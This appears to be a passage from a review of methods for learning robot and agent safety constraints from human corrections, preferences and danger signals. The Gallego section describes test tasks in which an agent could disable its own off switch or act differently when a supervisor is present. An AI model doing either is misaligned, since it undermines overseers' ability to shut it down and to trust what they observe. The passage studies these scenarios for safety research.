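The drone's learned constraint matched only the top edge of the gate. All the targets were above the gate, so the drone kept flying too high, and people had no reason to correct it near the bottom. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if it has to reach a target below the gate. The bound on corrections applies to situations where people correct the robot, so it guarantees little in places the robot has not been.

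In the water experiment, the constraint covered only the arm's position and angle, because the state of the water was hard to describe. People corrected the arm with the pot's nozzle sealed, and a later trial counted as a success if more than 50 g of water went into the sink. A robot could pass that test and still spill some water on the floor. A spill would matter if the robot were pouring a corrosive chemical, which is one of the uses the researchers have in mind.

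Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. One person told the drone to go up at the start, which ruled out the constraint it needed, and could not undo the mistake afterwards. Xie and colleagues suggest ruling out fewer candidate constraints after each correction or screening out likely mistakes, but they did not test either remedy.

### Tuning how cautious a barrier is

Engineers can also fix a safety limit and let people decide how cautiously the robot approaches it. A control barrier function h maps the robot's state to a number that is zero or more whenever the robot is safe. A filter changes any command that would make h fall too fast. In a common version, h can fall no faster than αh, so the robot has to slow down as it nears the limit and, in theory, never crosses it.

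For the half-metre rule, h is the distance to the person minus 0.5 m. With α at 1 per second, a robot 1.5 m away may approach at up to 1 m/s, and a robot 0.6 m away at up to 0.1 m/s. This blocks the fast pass, because one second before the robot draws level with the person, it is 2.09 m away and approaching at 1.92 m/s, but the filter allows only 1.59 m/s. With α at 6, the filter would allow the whole fast pass. People who dislike the fast pass could therefore prevent it by choosing a smaller α, without changing the formula for distance.

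Proving that the robot stays safe requires an accurate model of its movement and sensors. Engineers can allow for errors in the model, but if they assume the worst case for every error at once, the robot becomes too cautious to be useful. They usually tune these allowances by hand and give up part of the guarantee. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) used people's judgements to guide the tuning instead.

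The robot makes several runs with different settings. A person says which run was better and labels each as safe or unsafe. The program estimates a hidden score for each setting, on a scale where every safe setting scores above every unsafe one, and tries a new setting only if

estimated score + λ × uncertainty > safety threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and an untested setting has an estimated score of −1 with an uncertainty of 1.5. With λ at 1, the total is 0.5, so the robot tries the setting. With λ at 0.5, the total is −0.25, so it doesn't. In a simulation with invented scores, this rule reduced the number of unsafe settings the program tried and hardly affected how well it found the best one. The researchers then tuned a four-legged robot in simulation, in a laboratory and outdoors.

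Cosner and colleagues call the method "safety-aware" because it avoids unsafe settings without ruling them out. They accept this because the barrier function is still working, so they treat a run that someone labels unsafe as undesirable rather than catastrophic. *POLAR* (2022), which presents a software toolkit for learning from preferences, describes the experiment as preserving safety guarantees, but this is true only with qualifications. When something disturbs the robot, the theory allows h to fall below zero by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. And if someone prefers a setting that allows for less sensor error than the robot has, the proof no longer covers the robot, which a few smooth runs would not reveal.

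### From warnings to a written rule

A person may recognise danger without knowing which quantities a formal constraint should include. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests whether a language model can work out such a constraint. The model plans a route through a small grid and afterwards learns only which of its steps were dangerous. After three attempts, it writes up to ten rules in plain English, which are added to its instructions for the next three attempts. The model itself doesn't change, so the written rules contain everything it has learned.

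In one task, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it down leaves it stuck in a corner, while pushing it sideways takes two more steps but does no lasting damage. After one round of warnings, the model wrote that entering the box's square was dangerous from the north and safe from the west. A version given only the reward kept pushing the box down.

The median number of warnings in the final round was zero in all five grid tasks for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. However, avoiding warnings is not the same as performing well. In one task, a square is always dangerous but lowers the agent's visible score only when a supervisor is present. Gallego reports in the text that both models reached the best safe score of 41, but the results table lists a median of 25 for Claude.

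The rules are easy to read, but they can leave out the reason for a danger. In another task, the agent should not press a button that disables its own off switch. The model's rule was to avoid "cell B", which it called a dangerous hazard. Gallego counts this as correct reasoning, but the rule never mentions the off switch. The rule would be useless in a building where the button was in cell D. A person who read it could easily approve it, especially since people find it hard to spot flaws in formal rules.

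The warnings came from the simulator, which had access to the true safety score. One objection is that anyone who can produce such warnings could write the rule instead. Gallego replies that a reviewer might notice that pushing a box was wrong without being able to say which directions are dangerous. That is plausible and resembles the case of the fast pass, but no human reviewer took part.

When Gallego tested false warnings by having half of all harmless steps also trigger a warning, the safety score fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in the task with the supervisor. The model sometimes filtered out the false warnings by requiring a warning to appear in at least two attempts. The experiments did not include missed dangers, which are probably worse, as Gallego suspects, because a model has no reason to write a rule about a danger nobody flagged.

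This approach offers no guarantees. The rules cover only dangers the agent has already run into, unlike the behaviour rules that AI companies publish, which start from principles. The model may also fail to follow the rules, since they are only text in its instructions.

### A cost function drafted by a language model

If a language model writes a rule as a program, a machine can check it directly. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use this in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* to train robots from recordings that contain almost no accidents. Such recordings are common because people stop a robot before it crashes. They are also misleading, because a robot about to hit something at full speed still counts as safe in its last recorded moment.

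The researchers give a language model a safety rule in plain English and a description of the robot's sensors, and ask for a function that returns 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. The function must be stricter than the rule, flagging all 100 known unsafe examples and between 10% and 30% of the safe recordings. If the function fails, the model receives the percentages and tries again, up to ten times.

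In one task, a robot has to push a box while staying at least 0.3 m from hazards and not touching pillars. The model needed three drafts:

| Draft | Minimum distance from hazards | Minimum distance from pillars | Safe recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Accepted |

These false alarms are deliberate. The training program also learns a simulator from the recordings and uses it to predict what would happen if the robot acted differently. The simulator's errors grow with every step, so the program can identify a doomed state more reliably if the forbidden zone begins close to it. In these experiments, the program predicted only one step ahead.

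The extra strictness can also make up for poor measurements. In a task with a walking robot, the speed limit was 2.34, but the recordings gave the robot's speed only at the end of each step. The robot could break the limit earlier in the step. The first draft set its threshold 5% below the limit and caught 98 of the 100 unsafe examples. The second used 10% and caught 99, and the third used 15%.

The researchers added the method to three existing training programs and tested them on 17 simulated tasks. With the program that did best, the average cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, and the number of tasks with an acceptable cost rose from 0 to 15. The researchers counted a cost of 1 or less on their scale as acceptable, although the stated goal was no violations at all. The average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the best in the recordings. Revising the first draft helped,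 since the average cost was 1.45 without any feedback on it.

Xue and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the program recognises every state from which a violation is unavoidable. One assumption is that the learned simulator always includes the true outcome among its predictions, which they concede rarely holds in practice. A weaker theorem allows for limited errors. Another shows that adding the method will not make the training program underestimate danger more than it already did. All of these results concern the drafted cost function, so they would hold even if that function measured the wrong thing.

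The requirement to flag 10% to 30% of safe recordings is not directly connected to harm. How strict it makes a function depends on where the robot was when people recorded it. If the corridor robot's recordings came mostly from empty corridors, a function might have to require 3 m of clearance to flag enough of them, and the robot could then hardly pass anyone.

If the corridor robot's designer asked for half a metre of clearance, a suitably strict draft might require 0.7 m. That would forbid the fast pass at 0.6 m, but only because of the distance. It would also forbid the slow pass and allow the robot to rush past someone's back at 0.8 m. A person could add that run to the unsafe examples, and the draft would then fail its test. But in both of Xue and colleagues' worked examples, the feedback consisted of percentages and a request to be more or less conservative, and the language model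 responded each time by changing its thresholds. It might well raise the minimum distance to 0.9 m without adding a limit on speed, unless someone told it why the run was unsafe.
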